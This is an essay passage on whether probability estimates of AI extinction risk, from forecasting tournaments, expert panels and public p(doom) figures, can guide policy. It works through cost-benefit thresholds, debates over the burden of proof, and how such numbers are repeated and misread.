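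Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score can penalize understating a risk far more than overstating it, so they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. As they acknowledge in a footnote, her best report is actually the mean of the range. If she gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, she should report 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. Whether this counts as inflation depends on how the estimate is used. A government weighing costs against benefits needs the mean, because it has to allow for the possibility that 10% is right. But the tournament didn't pay people for accuracy on these questions, so the scoring rule can't have had much direct effect.

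Selection is a more plausible source of bias, and it may have raised the tournament experts' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They recognise that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but they set these reasons aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates. This argument is about who bears the burden of proof, and it gives no evidence that the estimates are too high.

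### Who is owed an explanation?

A government that stops companies from releasing their AI models openly owes a reason to the people who would have gained from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a minister can't justify a ban by saying that a panel of forecasters with a good record put the risk at 3%.

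Karger partly agrees. He told Rodriguez and Harris that American intelligence agencies had tried crowd forecasting and found it accurate, but didn't include the forecasts in their internal reports. Bureaucracy and weak incentives were partly to blame, but decision-makers also wanted to examine the reasons behind a forecast and weren't ready to act on a number alone. Karger thought this reluctance might be a good thing. His colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago do use a forecast of retail sales, because they understand the model and data behind it.

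Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, under this principle, it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. One reader of the essay also pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They can reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. But the people an AI disaster would kill haven't agreed to the risk either, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that it is negligible.

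Narayanan does value some forecasting. He advises FRI's LEAP panel and calls its work extremely valuable. The 2024 essay suggests why. Forecasts of AI's abilities, its effects on jobs, or military spending on it can be checked within a few years, so a good record on them is real evidence. Such forecasts can still mislead if the question defines its terms too narrowly. Metaculus users once gave a 96% probability to machines matching human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little. LEAP has since gone beyond the kinds of questions they recommend by asking its experts how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

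### Does every decision imply a probability?

Karger's main reply is that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. Holding a congressional hearing on extinction through AI already implies a belief that the risk is large enough to matter, but the participants rarely say how large they think it is. Molly Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, applies the same point to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk, and asks by how much. Hickman worked at Metaculus when she wrote this and had previously worked at FRI.

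A calculation shows how far this reply succeeds. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people and that a government values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $800 trillion. A policy that reduces the risk by a tenth prevents an expected loss of $80 billion if the risk starts at 0.1%, and $4 trillion if it starts at 5%, the median LEAP expert's figure for 2100. The next table applies this calculation to four invented policies that each reduce the risk by a tenth, ignoring discounting.

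| Policy | Cost | Other benefits | Worth adopting if the risk is above | At 0.1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences against cyberattacks | $60 billion | $90 billion | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing of new AI models | $40 billion | None | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| A slowdown costing 1% of a year's world output | $1 trillion | None | 1.25% | No | Yes |
| A slowdown costing 10% of a year's world output | $10 trillion | None | 12.5% | No | No |

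Any policy with a net cost below $80 billion passes at both probabilities, and any policy with a net cost above $4 trillion fails at both. The choice of probability changes the result only for policies with net costs between those amounts. For the cheaper slowdown, a government needs to know only whether the risk is above 1.25%, so it doesn't have to settle whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

A government that rejects this slowdown is therefore acting as if the risk were below 1.25%, but only if it accepts the other figures. It may instead doubt that a slowdown would help. If the slowdown reduced the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the threshold would rise to 12.5%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no probability of catastrophe could justify it. Karger is right that decisions depend on beliefs about the future, but we can't infer a government's probability from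 its decision without knowing what effect it expects the policy to have.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. Taken literally, this allows the cyber defences but excludes the outside testing, which does no good if there is no risk. That seems too strict for a measure worth taking at one chance in 2,000. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways proposed also requiring that a policy be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

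High estimates strongly affect this kind of calculation. Suppose a government gives the 5% estimate only a one-in-four chance of being right and otherwise believes the 0.1% estimate. It should act on the average, about 1.3%, and adopt the cheaper slowdown. Someone who suspects that the 5% comes from a self-selected group has good reason to dispute it before the government calculates that average.

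The choice depends just as much on how we value the loss from extinction. Some people include everyone who might be born in the future. If this made the loss a thousand times larger, even the $10 trillion slowdown would be worth adopting at any risk above 0.0125%. Both the 0.1% and 5% estimates would then support it, so the choice would depend on how much we owe to people who don't yet exist. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning from such a large loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

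### Using the numbers without trusting their size

Karger also defends the estimates as a common reference for debate. Someone can say they are less worried than FRI's experts and explain what they think the experts got wrong. He compares this with the American survey that has tracked professional forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect, because economists soon learn what inflation was, while forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades. But people can use estimates to find where they disagree before anyone knows the right answer. In FRI's 2023 project, for example, the camps agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100 but disagreed about what it would do.

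Words often conceal such differences. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that numbers communicate poorly, since they would use "techno-optimist" only for someone about a thousand times less worried. The example seems to be better evidence for Karger, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed that she saw a 15% chance of catastrophe.

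Stating probabilities as numbers also makes mistakes easier to catch, as an example from Hickman shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction through AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These answers are incoherent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman describes the rise as tenfold, which would have been coherent, but her figures make it a thousandfold. If a professional forecaster can make this mistake, policymakers will too, but nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only promised to become "more concerned".

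She also values changes in a forecast over time. On Metaculus, the estimated probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while the press published confident articles saying no invasion was coming. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting in geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works. Nobody can confirm in the same way that an estimate of extinction moved in the right direction. The estimate may also change because someone reworded the question, so only surveys that keep the same wording and format are worth tracking.

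A more modest defence is that rankings and differences may be right even if every estimate is too high or too low. For example, multiplying every estimate by ten leaves their order unchanged. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this defence. Both groups ranked AI first among the listed causes of extinction, though the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for a global catastrophe. But policies can't be ranked by the size of the danger alone, since the greatest danger may be the most expensive to reduce.

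When a government compares two policies aimed at the same danger, estimates of how much each would reduce the risk are more useful than estimates of the risk itself. If two policies cost the same and have no other effects, one that halves the risk is better than one that reduces it by a tenth, whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%. The government needs the probability only to decide whether either policy is worth the money. Forecasters would still have to estimate the two effects correctly, and there is little evidence that they can. When FRI's superforecasters rated the same near-term warning signs twice, their second answers had almost no relation to their first.

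### Why a low estimate is no case against safety work

A baseline estimate reflects what the forecaster expects to happen, including the laws governments will pass and the safety research companies will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of astronomers finding a large asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to divert it, and someone certain that they would succeed should put the risk of extinction at about zero. But it would be wrong to conclude that nobody needs to divert the asteroid, because the estimate is low only because the forecaster expects somebody to do so.

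The same mistake is easier to make with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of extinction would be 10% without serious safety work and 0.2% with it, and is 98% sure that the work will happen. Her baseline is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.4%, which is close to the superforecasters' median in 2022. If a government cancelled the work because the risk was only 0.4%, her estimate would rise to 10%. We don't know how many superforecasters reasoned like this, but Karger reports that they expected society to adopt AI gradually and under regulation.

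A high estimate can mislead in the opposite way. A forecaster might say 20% because she thinks nothing governments are likely to try would work. Her estimate would then be a reason to look for better ideas rather than to adopt any policy now on offer.

The reader who raised the asteroid example doubted that this could be fixed, and concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk. For climate change, researchers can describe a world without any effort to cut emissions and measure policies against it. AI has no natural equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. But a government considering one law needs only the risk with that law and the risk without it, assuming everyone else responds as expected in each case, not the risk in a world without any safety work. A single baseline estimate doesn't provide either of the figures it needs.

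### The figures of September 2026

The estimates that reached the public in September 2026 came from individuals rather than panels. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post received more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then wrote that he personally put the probability at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that this was not an official Anthropic estimate and that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

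Journalists soon collected other people's *p(doom)*, the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun declined to give a number, saying only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

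These figures changed meaning as people repeated them. Scribner describes Amodei's 10–25% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists it in a table of probabilities of human extinction. She also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. For someone who expects dangerous AI in the early 2030s, those six years could contain most of the risk.

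Hubinger's estimate is far above the elicited ones. The median LEAP expert, surveyed a few months earlier, gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance that everyone would die by 2036. The panel median refers to a fixed event and date, and FRI chose the panelists for their standing in their fields, though the median is still not a measurement. The public list consists of people who volunteered a number and whom reporters chose to quote, so its average would mean very little. However, the panel median doesn't show whether any panelists agree with Hubinger.

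Shendruk sees no value in either kind of number. She calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, and says that combining many such hunches only produces another one. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. But she goes too far when she adds that experts guess no better than her readers, because the public did much worse than the experts on the tournament's short-run questions. Nobody knows who guesses best on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, gave an estimate of 10–20% and said that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess.

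Other researchers supported the warning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Hickman complains about phrases like this, which could mean 2% or 40%.

Harford was more interested in what the numbers are for. People make predictions to help someone decide, but also to make small talk, attract attention or build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer who learned that King Louis XI of France meant to execute him, and so predicted that his own death would come three days before the king's. Harford wonders whether swapping p(doom) estimates helps people discuss how to regulate AI or helps them avoid that discussion.

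Amodei had come to a similar view of his own figure. When CNN asked him for a percentage, he said that he used to talk that way because it was easy, but that "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he preferred to say that the risk is very low if the world takes the right paths and could be above 10% if it takes the wrong ones. These are conditional forecasts, but nobody can check or use them without specific numbers. If he meant 2% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, an overall risk of 10% would imply a 29% chance that the world takes the wrong path, and people could argue about each figure.

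Amodei's proposals didn't rest on any particular probability. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* describes an essay in which he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed his idea of giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Evaluators cost little enough that a government that put the risk at 0.1% might well want them. People who put the risk at 0.1% are more likely to disagree with people who put it at 5% about a slowdown, whose benefit also depends on how far it goes. Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would leave the technology with the wrong people and make the danger very high.
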